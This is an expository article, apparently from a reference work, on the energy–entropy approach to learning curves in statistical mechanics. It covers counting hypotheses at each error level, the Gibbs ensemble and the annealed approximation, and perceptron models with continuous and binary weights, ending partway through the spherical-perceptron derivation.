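# Energy–entropy competition in the statistical mechanics of learning: how the number of hypotheses at each error level shapes the learning curve

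## What a learning curve is and why counting hypotheses matters

A machine that learns from examples usually makes fewer mistakes as the examples accumulate. Learning-curve theory describes how quickly the mistakes decrease, and whether they do so steadily or in sudden steps. Physicists and computer scientists developed one approach, the energy–entropy method, from the late 1980s onwards. It uses statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large systems from that of their many small parts.

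The method counts the possible rules at each level of error. A learning program chooses among these rules, and usually far more of them are badly wrong than nearly right. Examples rule out the badly wrong rules faster, but there are more of them to rule out. For a given number of examples, the balance between how fast rules are eliminated and how many there are largely determines how good the chosen rule is likely to be.

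### Hypotheses, errors and curves

A hypothesis is one input–output rule that the learner could choose, for example a neural network with one particular setting of its weights (its adjustable numbers). The learner receives a training sample of m inputs drawn independently at random from some source, each with its correct answer. The training error of a hypothesis is the fraction of those m examples that it gets wrong. Its generalisation error, written ε, is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from the same source. The learner can measure only the training error, which can be far from the generalisation error. For example, a lookup table of the training sample has a training error of zero but is no help with inputs outside the sample.

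The learning curve is the generalisation error as a function of the training set size, m. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an expectation, obtained by training the same algorithm on many different training sets of size m, averaging the resulting errors, and repeating this for other values of m. They distinguish it from the training curve, which follows a single run over successive passes through its data, although people who work on neural networks often use "learning curve" for both. The learning curve can be used to estimate how much more data would help and to identify when one algorithm is better on small samples and another on large ones.

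Viering and Loog find no universal shape for learning curves, but many curves in practice are smooth. The best known today are the scaling laws of large neural networks. According to Novikov's *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the error of these networks falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponents that stay stable over five to six orders of magnitude. Novikov also argues that three distinct mechanisms generate curves of indistinguishable shape, so one cannot infer a learner's inner structure from its curve. The energy–entropy method works in the opposite direction, deriving the curve from the contents of the hypothesis class.

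In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck give a small example of a learning curve that can be traced in full. They use a perceptron, a single-layer network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Its 20 inputs hold two ten-digit binary numbers, and it must report which is larger. An untrained perceptron is right half the time, so the curve starts at ε = 0.5. They trained the perceptron until it got every training example right, and averaged the result over 1,000 random training sets. The error was already rather small after a few hundred examples, out of about a million possible inputs (2²⁰).

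After that, progress is slow for a reason specific to the task. Training first fixes the weights on the three leading digits of each number, and once those are correct, the perceptron gets 15 inputs out of 16 right. Inputs that carry information about the last digits are rare. According to Engel and Van den Broeck, the perceptron learns so much from so few examples because it can implement only a very limited set of rules, and number comparison happens to be one of them. Choosing the right rule from a limited set is comparatively easy. This is already an argument about counting, but a vague one, and making it precise requires a setting in which the rules can be counted.

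The usual choice is the teacher–student setting. A fixed rule, the teacher, labels the examples, and a network, the student, learns from those labelled examples alone. The theorist knows the rule. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, notes that the theorist can therefore explicitly control the complexity of both the rule and the student, and can measure success directly as agreement between student and teacher. The rule is realisable if some setting of the student's weights reproduces it exactly. When the rule is realisable and the labels are error-free, at least one hypothesis always fits the whole training sample, which keeps the counting simple.

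### How many hypotheses survive the examples

The hypotheses that fit every training example make up the version space, a term Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, credit to Mitchell in 1977. Before any examples, the version space is the entire hypothesis class. Each example then removes the hypotheses that get it wrong. A learner that must reach zero training error has to output one of the remaining hypotheses, so its generalisation error depends on which ones remain.

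By definition, a hypothesis with generalisation error ε gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gets all m of them right with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ten examples, this probability is about 0.6% at ε = 0.4 and about 60% at ε = 0.05.

Now suppose that Q hypotheses share the same error ε. Such a group is an error shell. Averaged over training samples, the number of survivors in the shell is

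Q(1 − ε)^m.

This average is exact even though hypotheses do not survive independently. Two networks that differ in a single weight, for instance, tend to fail on the same examples. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent, so these correlations do not change the expected number of surviving hypotheses. They do affect how much the number for a particular training sample can differ from that average.

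As a simple example, suppose a class consists of 1,000,000 hypotheses with error 0.4, 100 with error 0.05, and one perfect hypothesis.

| Examples m | Expected survivors at ε = 0.4 | Expected survivors at ε = 0.05 | Perfect | Mean error of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 6,047 | 60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 37 | 36 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 21 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 90 | practically 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

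The last column weights each error level by its expected number of survivors. It approximates the error of a learner that picks at random from the version space.

The first ten examples eliminate more than 99% of the bad hypotheses, but the mean error hardly changes because the remaining 6,047 still outnumber the good ones by a hundred to one. Each example multiplies the number of bad hypotheses by 0.6 and the number of good ones by 0.95, so the ratio of bad to good falls by a factor of about 1.6. The ratio starts at 10,000, reaches one at m = 20, and is about 0.01 by m = 30. The mean error falls from 0.40 to 0.05 over the same stretch, and the drop is centred on m = 20, where the two counts are equal.

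The sudden improvement at m = 20 is a property of the whole population of hypotheses. A single hypothesis with error 0.4 has the same 40% chance of failing on the twentieth example as on the first. The improvement depends on the number of hypotheses at each error level (1,000,000 and 100) as much as on the errors themselves (0.4 and 0.05). If there were only 1,000 bad hypotheses, the crossing would come at m = 5.

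The second change in the table, from the 100 good hypotheses to the perfect one, is much slower. The two counts cross at about m = 90, but each example changes their ratio by only 5%, so the error falls gradually over many dozens of examples with no visible step. A crossing produces a steep drop only where the two shells differ substantially in error.

An expected count of 0.2 means that most training samples leave no bad hypothesis, while a minority leave one or more. Such an average can therefore misrepresent the typical sample, and dividing one average count by another, as the last column does, is an approximation.

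### Entropy and energy

With realistic networks the counts are astronomically large, and it is easier to work with their logarithms. Taking the natural logarithm of the expected number of survivors gives

ln[Q(1 − ε)^m] = ln Q + m ln(1 − ε).

The first term grows with the number of hypotheses in the shell. The second is negative for any ε above zero, and it becomes more negative with every example. Dividing both by N, the number of weights, puts them on a common scale. The first term becomes the entropy, s(ε) = (ln Q)/N. The second, with its sign reversed, becomes the energy term, −α ln(1 − ε), where α = m/N is the load, the number of examples per weight. The expected number of survivors at error ε is then

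exp{N[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]}.

The energy term minus the entropy is the free energy. Where it is lowest, the survivors are most numerous.

The invented class fits this scheme if one treats it as a network with 20 weights that each take one of two values, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The entropy is then 0.69 for the bad shell, 0.23 for the good shell and zero for the perfect hypothesis. At 20 examples the load is α = 1, and the energy terms of the first two shells are 0.51 and 0.05. Entropy minus energy is then 0.18 for both, which corresponds to the crossing in the table. At α = 0.5 the difference is 0.44 for the bad shell and 0.20 for the good shell. At α = 1.5 the bad shell's difference is −0.08, and a negative value means that the expected number of surviving hypotheses in that shell is below one.

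The terms "energy" and "entropy" can mislead. They come from the Gibbs ensemble, a probability distribution that physicists use for states of matter and later applied to hypotheses. Here, energy is only a penalty for wrong predictions. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses at a given error level, or of their volume when the weights are continuous. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, warn that this is not the thermodynamic entropy. It has nothing to do with heat or with disorder in the computer.

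For a realisable rule, the energy term is the same function in every problem. Only the entropy term s(ε) is specific to the problem. It depends on the hypothesis class, the target rule and the distribution of inputs, and it is fixed before the first example arrives. More data makes the energy curve steeper but does not change the entropy curve.

### Why examples and weights must grow together

In the 20-weight class the drop is steep but not abrupt. The ratio of bad to good survivors falls from 10:1 to 1:10 between about m = 15 and m = 25, a span of about ten examples, or half the number needed to reach the crossing. If the network has 2,000 weights and the same entropy per weight, there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ bad hypotheses and 10²⁰⁰ good ones, and the crossing moves to about m = 2,004. Each example still changes the ratio by a factor of 1.6, so the same fall still takes about ten examples, from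 1,999 to 2,009. Measured in examples per weight, the fall runs from α = 0.75 to α = 1.25 with 20 weights, but only from 1.000 to 1.005 with 2,000. As N grows further, the drop approaches a vertical step.

Physicists call this the thermodynamic limit: m and N both go to infinity while their ratio α stays fixed. The effect disappears if either m or N is held fixed. If m stays fixed while the network grows, there are too few examples to matter and nothing is learned. If the class stays fixed while m grows, the curve ends in a smooth exponential tail. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues derive this tail for any finite class H in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). They show that the probability that some imperfect hypothesis survives n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n, where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ε is the smallest nonzero error among them. In the invented class ε is 0.05, so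 the tail shrinks by 5% per example, a rate that doesn't depend on the million bad hypotheses that govern the whole early part of the curve.

The limit also matches the way experimenters often talk, as Haussler, Kearns and colleagues remark in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, since they ask how a network performs with half as many examples as parameters, or with ten times as many. Taking the limit means assuming that the entropy per weight approaches a definite function s(ε) as the network grows. Haussler and colleagues point out that this can fail, for example if each larger class differs radically from the one before, or if the target rules vary erratically from one size to the next. Any real network is also finite, so the most one can observe is a very steep stretch of curve.

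### Smooth bounds and sharp predictions

The standard mathematical theory of generalisation, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, uses much less information. It summarises a class by its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a realisable rule, the theory guarantees that any hypothesis that fits the sample has an error of at most roughly d/m, up to a logarithmic factor, for every distribution of inputs. Because the bound is so general, it is always a smooth curve of the same form. Bousquet and colleagues describe such worst-case rates as the upper envelope of all the learning curves that different distributions produce. An individual curve can lie well below the envelope and have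 a different shape. Even where the shape is right, the constant may be loose. In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues calculated an error of about 0.62d/m for a random consistent perceptron under uniform distributions, compared with a general bound of 2d/m.

The energy–entropy method needs the whole function s(ε), while VC theory needs only one number, but it aims to give a more detailed answer. It aims to predict the generalisation error at each load α, including whether the error declines gradually or drops suddenly, at which load a drop occurs, and how much error remains afterwards. The prediction can differ sharply between networks that look almost alike. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that the error eventually falls in inverse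 proportion to the number of examples when the weights vary smoothly, but can drop discontinuously to zero when the weights are discrete.

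## 1987 to 1992: from enumerating small networks to the Gibbs ensemble

The entropy curve is fixed before training, so a computer can find it for a small enough network by trying every setting of the weights. Researchers began counting networks in 1987. Within a few years they had a formula for the whole learning curve and a version for learners that tolerate some mistakes.

### Counting the networks that implement a function

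In 1987 Carnevali and Patarnello trained networks of Boolean logic gates, which turn one string of bits into another. They used simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and accepts harmful ones less and less often. According to *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues, 2013), Carnevali and Patarnello described the outcome by a "learning probability", the probability that a network is right on every possible input once training has made it right on every example in the sample.

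If training is equally likely to end at any network that fits the sample, the learning probability is the number of networks that implement the target function divided by the number that fit the sample. If 1,000 networks implement the target and another 3,000 fit the sample but fail elsewhere, the learning probability is 25%. It rises with further examples, because they eliminate some of the 3,000 but none of the 1,000.

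Goudarzi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with networks of 50 gates and a genetic algorithm in place of annealing. The tasks included reporting whether the number of ones in the input was odd and combining two strings bit by bit with a logical AND. On both of these tasks, networks with more input bits needed a smaller fraction of the possible inputs to reach a learning probability of one. A smaller fraction can still be a larger number of examples, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs.

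Also in 1987, Denker, Schwartz and colleagues, a group centred on AT&T Bell Laboratories, approached the count through information theory. *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* proposed a way to measure the entropy of a learning task and how efficiently a network extracts information from its examples. Denker and Wittner (1988) gave a simplified version of the argument in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*. They imagined a very large number of copies of one network, each with different, fixed weights. The experimenter shows every example to every copy and discards the copies that answer wrongly. The remaining copies form the version space.

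Denker and Wittner sorted the copies by the function they implement. With n binary inputs there are 2ⁿ possible input patterns and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no functions. On average, an example eliminates at most half of the functions that remain, so a network that can implement every function needs 2ⁿ examples. With ten inputs, it would have to see all 1,024 patterns and would have none left to generalise to. A more restricted architecture that can implement only 2^S₀ functions needs fewer examples, about S₀ at maximal efficiency.

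To estimate S₀, Denker and Wittner started from the number of bits needed to write down all the weights. This number overstates S₀ because many weight settings give the same function. The function stays the same if two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) are exchanged, or if every weight into and out of one hidden unit changes sign. With three hidden units, these symmetries alone give 48 equivalent settings. Adjusting a weight very finely often has no effect either, and Denker and Wittner argued that the useful precision grows only as the logarithm of the number of connections to a unit. For L fully connected layers of N units each, they estimated roughly LN² log N bits. Such a network has about LN² weights, so the data requirement grows slightly faster than the number of weights.

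However, the estimate treats all wrong functions as equally easy to eliminate. An example halves the number of survivors only if the typical wrong function has an error of one half. A function that disagrees with the target on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of surviving 100 examples. Predicting how the error declines requires the number of functions at each distance from the target, which S₀ does not provide.

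### Exhaustive learning

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, obtained those numbers by brute force. For a small Boolean task, they numerically explored the whole ensemble of layered networks with binary weights and calculated how its entropy and average performance changed with the size of the training set. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991) describe the task and the theory in detail in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*. The network receives a row of 9 to 11 bits and must indicate whether the row contains two or more separate clumps of ones. For example, 0111000110 has two clumps and 0001111000 has one.

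The task looks easy to a person, who sees at once which bits are neighbours. A fully connected network lacks this information, so scrambling the order of the bits makes the task no harder for it. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) had already used this problem to show the value of a smaller class. In its simulations, restricting each hidden unit to a limited patch of inputs lowered the entropy of the architecture, and the trained networks generalised better.

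Entropy in this work means something slightly different from s(ε). Let R(f) be the share of weight settings that implement function f. The entropy is

S = −Σ R(f) log₂ R(f),

in bits, summed over all functions. If K functions have equal shares, S equals log₂ K. It is a single number that measures how varied the functions are, whereas s(ε) gives a separate count for each error level. After m examples, the same formula applied to the surviving settings gives S_m. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so under perfectly efficient training S_m would fall by one for each example. In practice the decline slows down, because the survivors come to agree on most inputs and another example of that kind eliminates few of them.

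The learning curve itself follows from a short calculation. Let g = 1 − ε be the probability that a hypothesis is right on a new example, and let ρ₀(g) be the distribution of g over all weight settings before training. Since a setting survives m examples with probability g^m, the average volume of surviving settings at ability g is proportional to g^m ρ₀(g). Dividing by the total over all g gives the distribution after m examples:

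ρ_m(g) = g^m ρ₀(g) / ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg.

The average ability of the survivors, G(m), is the mean of g under this distribution. It comes to

G(m) = ∫ g^(m+1) ρ₀(g) dg / ∫ g^m ρ₀(g) dg,

or the mean of g^(m+1) divided by the mean of g^m, with both means taken before training. The denominator is the expected share of settings that fit m examples and the numerator is the expected share that fit m + 1, so the ratio estimates the chance that a survivor gets the next example right. The mean errors in the table of the invented class are values of 1 − G(m).

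According to Schwartz and colleagues, the learning curve depends only on ρ₀(g), the distribution of generalisation abilities over the ensemble, which is known before learning begins. Architectures with quite different wiring therefore have the same curve if they have the same ρ₀(g).

The formula is approximate because its denominator is the volume averaged over samples rather than the volume that remains after a particular sample. Hertz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the volume is self-averaging, meaning nearly the same for all probable samples. They expect this to hold as long as m is small compared with the number of possible inputs. That condition is restrictive for a ten-input network, which has only 1,024 possible inputs. How much the approximation matters in large networks became a separate question.

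For large m, the factor g^m suppresses all hypotheses except those close to g = 1, so the end of the learning curve depends on how ρ₀(g) behaves there. If ρ₀(g) is uniform between 0 and 1, the integrals give a mean error of 1/(m + 2), or 1.9% after 50 examples and 1.0% after 100. If instead half of the weight settings are perfect and the other half have an error of 0.1, the mean error is 0.05% after 50 examples and 0.0003% after 100. This decline is exponential, like the tail for any finite class, because there is a gap between the perfect hypotheses and the next best. Without a gap, some imperfect hypotheses are always accurate enough to fit the latest examples, and the error falls only as 1/m.

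Schwartz and colleagues put their estimated ρ₀(g) into the formula and compared the result with a direct calculation of G(m). According to Hertz and colleagues, the two curves differed quantitatively because numerical errors had accumulated in ρ₀(g), but they had the same shape, including an exponential approach to perfect performance. The agreement supports the averaging step. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because both curves describe a random choice among the networks that fit the examples. Hertz and colleagues raise this objection, noting that a training program adjusts the weights along a path that may favour some regions of weight space over others.

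### From a strict test to the Gibbs ensemble

Exhaustive learning keeps a hypothesis only if it fits every example. This test is too strict for a network with continuous outputs, which rarely matches an answer exactly, and for a learner that stops before its training error reaches zero. In 1989 Tishby, Levin and Solla replaced the strict test with a gradual one, and restated the theory in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990).

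Tishby, Levin and Solla began with the consistency condition that minimising a network's total error, as a training program does, must be equivalent to maximising its likelihood, as a statistician would. The total error is the sum of the errors on the individual examples, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed answers if the network were their true source.

Errors add up over independent examples, while likelihoods multiply. Let φ(e) be the likelihood of an example on which the network's error is e. For two examples, the product φ(e₁)φ(e₂) must depend only on the sum e₁ + e₂. The smooth functions with this property are exponentials, so

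φ(e) = exp(−βe) / z(β).

The condition does not determine the value of the positive number β. The factor z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the argument works only if z(β) is the same for every network. This holds for a squared error on real-valued outputs, because the area under a bell curve does not depend on its centre. It also holds for a yes-or-no task, where e is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so z(β) = 1 + exp(−β) for every network.

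Bayes' rule then converts the likelihood of the data into a probability for each setting w of the weights:

P(w) = P₀(w) exp[−βE(w)] / Z.

Here P₀(w) is the probability of w before training, and E(w) is the total error on the training sample, which for a yes-or-no task is the number of mistakes. This distribution is the Gibbs ensemble. Its normalising factor Z, the partition function, is the sum of P₀(w) exp[−βE(w)] over all settings of the weights, or the integral if the weights are continuous.

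The temperature T = 1/β determines how much weight the ensemble gives to hypotheses that make training mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, one can also read it as an assumed rate of wrong labels, with β = 2.2 corresponding to one wrong label in ten. As T approaches zero, only the hypotheses with the fewest training mistakes keep any weight, and for a realisable rule these make up the version space. At very high temperatures, the training sample has almost no influence on the weights.

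A small case shows what happens in between. Suppose that on one sample of 20 examples, 1,000,000 hypotheses make eight mistakes each, 100 make one mistake each, and one makes none. All are equally probable before training.

| Temperature T | Share with 8 mistakes | Share with 1 mistake | Share with none | Mean number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.3% | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 92% | 7% | 1.0 |
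| 0.2 | practically 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.4 |

At T = 1, each mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by e, about 2.7. Seven extra mistakes divide it by about 1,100, which is too little to offset the worse hypotheses' 10,000 to 1 advantage in number. At T = 0.5, seven extra mistakes divide the weight by about 1.2 million, and the 100 better hypotheses dominate.

The same competition takes place in large networks. Let e now be the number of training mistakes per weight, E/N, and suppose that exp[N s(e)] hypotheses share each value. Together they contribute exp{N[s(e) − βe]} to the partition function, apart from a constant factor. When N is large, the largest of these contributions outweighs all the others, so, as Biehl shows,

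−(ln Z)/N = the minimum over e of [βe − s(e)].

The bracket is again an energy term minus an entropy. In physicists' units, the free energy is F = −T ln Z, which is NT times the left-hand side. Derivatives of ln Z give measurable quantities, such as the average number of training mistakes, which is the rate at which −ln Z increases with β.

These groups collect hypotheses by their mistakes on one sample. To return to generalisation error, one averages Z over samples. On each example, a hypothesis with generalisation error ε picks up a factor of exp(−β) with probability ε and a factor of 1 otherwise. The average factor is 1 − ε(1 − exp(−β)). With exp[N s(ε)] hypotheses in each error shell and m = αN examples, the average partition function is a sum of terms

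exp{N[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε(1 − exp(−β)))]}.

At T = 0, exp(−β) vanishes and the energy term is again −α ln(1 − ε). At high temperatures it is approximately αβε, which is linear in ε. Using the average of Z in this way is called the annealed approximation, and exhaustive learning makes the same approximation when it averages the denominator.

### Fixing the temperature or the training error

In the Gibbs ensemble, the theorist chooses a temperature, which determines the training error. People who train networks usually stop at a chosen training error instead, with no temperature in mind. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, derived the theory by starting from a chosen training error, without using statistical mechanics.

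They assumed that the result of training depends mainly on the model, the data and the final training error, and little on the details of the procedure. Many distributions over the weights have a given average training error. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds the least information to the prior P₀(w). This distribution maximises the entropy relative to P₀, subject to the constraints that the probabilities add up to one and the average training error equals the chosen value. The solution is again P₀(w) exp[−βE(w)]/Z, but here β is a Lagrange multiplier, adjusted until the constraint on the training error holds. A lower training error requires a larger β, so a simple search finds the right value.

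In the table, an average of one mistake in 20 corresponds to T = 0.5. Specifying the average and specifying the temperature are less interchangeable near a jump. At T = 0.76, the hypotheses with eight mistakes and those with one have equal shares, and the average is about 4.4 mistakes. Prescribing that average gives a mixture of good and bad hypotheses, none of which makes four or five mistakes. In a large network, a small change of temperature would shift the whole ensemble from one group to the other.

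Bilbro and Van den Bout used the annealed approximation to recover the ratio found in exhaustive learning. They replaced g, the strict probability of fitting an example, with the average of exp(−βe) over possible examples. The mean of this quantity's (m + 1)th power, divided by the mean of its mth power, predicts performance. Their result agrees with that of Tishby, Levin and Solla up to the factor z(β).

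The derivation also covers problems that have no input–output pairs. In the simple case of estimating a constant from noisy measurements, Bilbro and Van den Bout showed that predictions can be best when training stops before reaching the lowest possible error. This happens when the prior is confident but wrong and there are few measurements.

For a harder test they used a competitive network, in which 20 units on a line move towards nearby data points until their positions reflect the density of the data. They trained the network 5,000 times, each time on 40 randomly chosen points. The theory predicted an error on the full distribution of 0.017 for networks trained to an error of 0.01, and 0.021 for those trained to 0.02. The measured errors agreed qualitatively with these predictions but scattered around them. The predictions were not valid when there were fewer data points than units. Changing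 the prior had little effect on the number of examples at which the predicted curve levelled off, which is reassuring because the choice of prior is largely arbitrary.

### Learning transitions in Boolean networks

Van den Broeck and Kawai returned to networks of Boolean gates in 1990. They studied the number of networks that realise each function, which they called the function's phase volume, according to Goudarzi and colleagues. They built networks at random and recorded the function each one realised. The functions' probabilities differed enormously, and the number of functions at a given probability followed an inverse power of that probability, a pattern called Zipf's law. The distribution hardly changed once the networks reached a minimum size. *Zipf's criticality in learning systems* reports the same pattern for many other learning machines in regimes where learning is possible.

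They then examined the effect of teaching in three ways: with an approximate theory, by eliminating networks from the random collection, and by training networks with a form of simulated annealing. The networks could learn some functions from a limited part of the possible inputs. These functions had a larger phase volume than the functions that differed from them on only a few inputs.

The counting argument explains why the neighbours matter. Once the examples have eliminated the distant functions, the survivors agree with the target almost everywhere. If the target has more networks than its neighbours, a random survivor probably implements the target. If a neighbour has far more networks, a random survivor probably implements that neighbour until the sample includes one of the few inputs on which the two functions disagree. A target with a large phase volume can therefore still take many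 examples to learn if a neighbour's volume is much larger.

On more complex problems, the transition occurred at a smaller fraction of the inputs and became sharper. Van den Broeck and Kawai took this as a sign of a genuine phase transition in the limit of large problems.

### Does a gap explain exponential learning curves?

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, tested the prediction about gaps on networks trained by back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. They used two pairs of tasks. In the majority task, the network must report whether more than half of its binary inputs are 1. In the threshold task, the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network must report whether their sum exceeds half the number of inputs. The harder pair adds one binary input to each task, and the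 network must report whether this input disagrees with the majority or threshold result of the others (an exclusive or, XOR).

They used networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units for the simple tasks, and trained 20 at each sample size from 40 to 500. For the XOR tasks, they used networks with 26 inputs and three hidden units, and trained 40 at each size from 40 to 1,000. They tested each network on 2,048 new examples and discarded runs that failed to fit the training sample. They fitted two curves to the average errors, an exponential, A exp(−m/m₀), and one of the form B/(m + a). The table gives the better fit for each task, measured by r² (1 is perfect).

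| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Better fit | r² of that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 binary | 0 | exponential | 0.982 |
| Threshold | 50 real | 0 | 1/m | 0.996 |
| Majority-XOR | 26 binary | 3 | exponential | 0.994 |
| Threshold-XOR | 25 real, 1 binary | 3 | 1/m | 0.997 |

The binary tasks gave exponential curves and the real-valued tasks gave 1/m curves, although the two tasks in each pair used the same architecture. The real-valued results were within a small constant factor of one of the worst-case bounds from VC theory, and the binary results were well below it.

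For majority-XOR, the evidence is weaker than the r² suggests. Cohn and Tesauro also generated data from each fitted curve, with realistic noise, to see how well a correct model should fit. By this test, both the exponential and the 1/m curve were plausible for majority-XOR. They had also left out samples smaller than 200 for the XOR tasks, because the curves changed shape below that size. For the simple majority task, the test clearly favoured the exponential, but only up to about ten examples per weight.

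These are the two kinds of curve that the theory allows, but its explanation for the exponential ones, a gap near perfect performance, did not hold up. Preliminary results for the majority function suggested no such gap, and in the later journal version, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), Cohn and Tesauro reported finding no evidence of one in the cases with exponential curves.

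Majority has no useful gap when the weights are continuous. A perceptron with equal weights and 50 inputs can compute majority exactly. Raising the weights of any 25 inputs very slightly, with a suitable threshold, makes it wrong on exactly one input pattern, in which those 25 bits are 1 and the others are 0. Its error is then 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A gap this small cannot produce an exponential decline within 500 examples.

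Cohn and Tesauro suggested that back-propagation might for some reason avoid the nearly perfect solutions, creating an "inductive gap" that the hypothesis class itself does not have. If it does not, they wrote, either the theory does not apply to back-propagation or some other mechanism must produce the exponential learning curve. The first suggestion is consistent with the objection of Hertz and colleagues that training does not choose at random among the networks that fit the training examples.

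The construction also depends on weights that can change by tiny amounts. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the smallest change flips the sign of one weight, and the nearest rivals of the correct rule make many more mistakes. Enumeration is impractical even for 50 binary weights, which have about 10¹⁵ settings, but theorists could calculate the entropy curve directly for a single-layer perceptron.

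## 1990 to 1992: a gradual curve and a sudden drop in two perceptrons

For a single-layer perceptron with random inputs, the entropy curve can be derived in a few lines of geometry or counting. In 1990 Sompolinsky and colleagues used this to compare two perceptrons that differ only in the weights they allow. The spherical perceptron has continuous weights with a fixed total length. The binary perceptron has weights of +1 or −1 only, and is also called the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets whose atoms point either up or down. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby worked out both models in detail in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). In both, the teacher is a perceptron of the same type as the student, so the rule is realisable, but only the binary perceptron's error drops suddenly to zero.

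### From overlap to generalisation error

Multiplying all the weights of a perceptron by the same positive number does not change the sign of its output. One can therefore scale the student's weights w and the teacher's weights w* so that the squares of each set add up to N, the number of weights. Binary weights do this automatically. The overlap between student and teacher is then

R = (1/N) Σ wᵢ wᵢ*.

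It is the cosine of the angle θ between the two weight vectors, so it equals 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The generalisation error depends on the weights only through R. If the components of an input are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then for large N the student's and teacher's weighted sums, each divided by √N, are approximately normal with variance one. Biehl shows that their covariance is R. The student and teacher disagree when the two sums have opposite signs.

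A picture gives the probability of this directly. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors affects the answers, and every direction in that plane is equally likely. The student's answer changes at the line perpendicular to w, and the teacher's at the line perpendicular to w*. These lines cross at the same angle θ as the vectors, so the two perceptrons disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, which gives

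ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

A student with no overlap (R = 0) has an error of 50%. The error is still 14% at R = 0.9, 4.5% at R = 0.99 and 1.4% at R = 0.999. Close to R = 1, it shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R, which matters a great deal for the binary perceptron.

All students with the same overlap form one error shell, so a single number, the overlap, replaces the N weights. We still need to find how many students each shell contains and how strongly the examples penalise that shell.

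### The high-temperature limit

At high temperature, a single training mistake hardly changes a student's probability in the Gibbs ensemble, but the student can still learn from correspondingly many examples. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* therefore defines the high-temperature limit by letting the temperature and the number of examples per weight both go to infinity, while the product of the inverse temperature β and the number of examples per weight stays fixed.

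In the formulas for this limit, α stands for that product:

α = βm/N, and not m/N.

At a temperature of 100, for example, α = 2 means 200 examples per weight. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, notes that α is the only parameter left in the model. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of examples.

With so many examples, the training error of every student almost equals its generalisation error. Take a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights at a temperature of 100 and α = 2, which means 200,000 examples. A student with ε = 0.3 makes about 60,000 training mistakes, give or take 200, so its training error is within about 0.1 percentage points of 30%. Some of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible students will deviate by much more than that, but none will have a training error more than about four percentage points below its generalisation error. At a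 temperature of 10,000 and the same α, this margin shrinks to 0.4 points, and in the limit of infinite temperature it disappears.

A student with generalisation error ε then makes mε mistakes, and its weight in the ensemble is exp(−βmε), or exp(−Nαε). Since this holds for practically every training sample, it makes no difference whether one averages the partition function or its logarithm. The annealed approximation is exact in this limit. The shell at overlap R contributes exp{−N[αε(R) − s(R)]} to the partition function, and the free energy per weight is

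f(R) = αε(R) − s(R).

For large N, nearly all the students in the ensemble have the overlap at which f(R) is lowest.

Biehl sums up the limit as "almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". It describes an extremely noisy learner with an enormous training sample, which is far from how anyone trains a network. The limit is useful because the learning curve follows from two simple functions, ε(R) and s(R), and only s(R) differs between the two perceptrons.

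### Continuous weights: a gradual curve

The students of the spherical perceptron lie on the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. Those with overlap R lie on a circle of latitude around the teacher, or more exactly on a smaller sphere with one dimension fewer. Relative to the large sphere, its radius is √(1 − R²). For large N its volume is proportional to (1 − R²)^(N/2), so apart from a constant the entropy is

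s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²).

The entropy is highest at R = 0. With 1,000 weights, the volume of students at R = 0.1 is 0.7% of the volume at R = 0. So before training, nearly every student is almost perpendicular to the teacher and has an error close to 0.5.

The free energy is

f(R) = (α/π) arccos R − ½ ln(1 − R²).

To find its minimum, set the derivative with respect to R to zero. This gives

α = πR/√(1 − R²), or R = α/√(α² + π²).

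The expression for α rises from zero to infinity as R goes from 0 to 1, so each α has exactly one solution for R. The free energy has a single minimum, which moves smoothly towards the teacher as examples accumulate.

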